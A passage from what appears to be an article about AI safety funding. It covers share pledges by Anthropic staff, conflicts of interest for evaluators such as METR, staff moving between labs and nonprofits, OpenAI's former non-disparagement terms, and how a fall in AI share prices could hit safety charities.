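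Defenders of staff donors think these donors are sincere and know things that others don't. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that Anthropic's employees seemed "very smart and morally motivated" and that he mostly trusted them to keep their pledges. He would be enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry, since they understand it better than anyone. One Anthropic employee has written that owning shares does not affect their decisions much, and that being able to direct the money to good causes is worth the conflict of interest. They had considered irrevocably committing all their shares to charity, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one employee had nothing to gain.

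Sincerity doesn't remove the conflict, and Wenar himself warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. An honest donor who believes that Anthropic is making the world safer will naturally support groups that share this belief. Transformer expects the money to go to evaluations, alignment research and practical governance work rather than to organisations such as MIRI and PauseAI. This would be channelling of the kind that Jenkins and Eckert found in the civil rights movement. METR can protect its own independence by refusing the money, but other moderate organisations could still accept it and grow larger than the companies' harshest critics.

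### People who move between companies and nonprofits

Staff have moved in both directions for years. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the best-known analyses of existential risk from AI, followed Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic also recruits directly from the effective altruism movement, and three of its recruiters registered for the movement's San Francisco conference in February 2026. Barnes went the other way, working at OpenAI before starting METR. METR's technical staff now include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research.

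An assessment group benefits from hiring people who know how a company trains its models and where it might hide a weakness. They may also hold shares in the company, have friends there or hope to return. The group can require new staff to sell their shares and keep them away from work on a recent employer, but it can do little about their hope of a better-paid job later. That hope may influence more people than donations do, because staff would receive the salary themselves, while donations go to their employer.

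OpenAI has also used shares to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, it asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. He went on to start the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of how dangerous AI could arise. He was able to leave and keep his independence, but most people would find it hard to risk that much money.

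### If AI shares fall

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on their third day of trading. Over those days, TechCrunch's estimate for the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match would have fallen from $156 billion to about $144 billion. The promised shares total about 3 billion, three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking listing. If charities all tried to sell at once, they would push the price down, as the Future of Life Institute probably did when it sold Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency.

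Even if the shares fell to half the offer price, the pledges in the table would still be worth about $124 billion, or 67 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. The pledges are not binding, however, and the founders could change their minds in a slump.

Organisations that expand before the money arrives are at greater risk. Several of Coefficient Giving's grantees are growing quickly, partly because Coefficient Giving expects new donors later. If AI shares fell sharply in early 2027, most employees would still be unable to give, and Moskovitz and Tallinn might have less to give. An organisation could then lose its current and expected donors in the same month. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders offers less protection if they would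 all lose money at the same time.

A crash would also help assessors in some ways. AI companies would probably hire and pay less, so METR could recruit people it cannot afford now. If investors stopped paying for larger models, AI might advance more slowly, giving assessors more time. Organisations can prepare by asking for multi-year grants in cash, selling donated shares as soon as they are allowed to, and keeping a year or two of spending in reserve. Donors can help by selling some of their AI shares before charities need the money, though those who expect AI to transform the economy may be reluctant.
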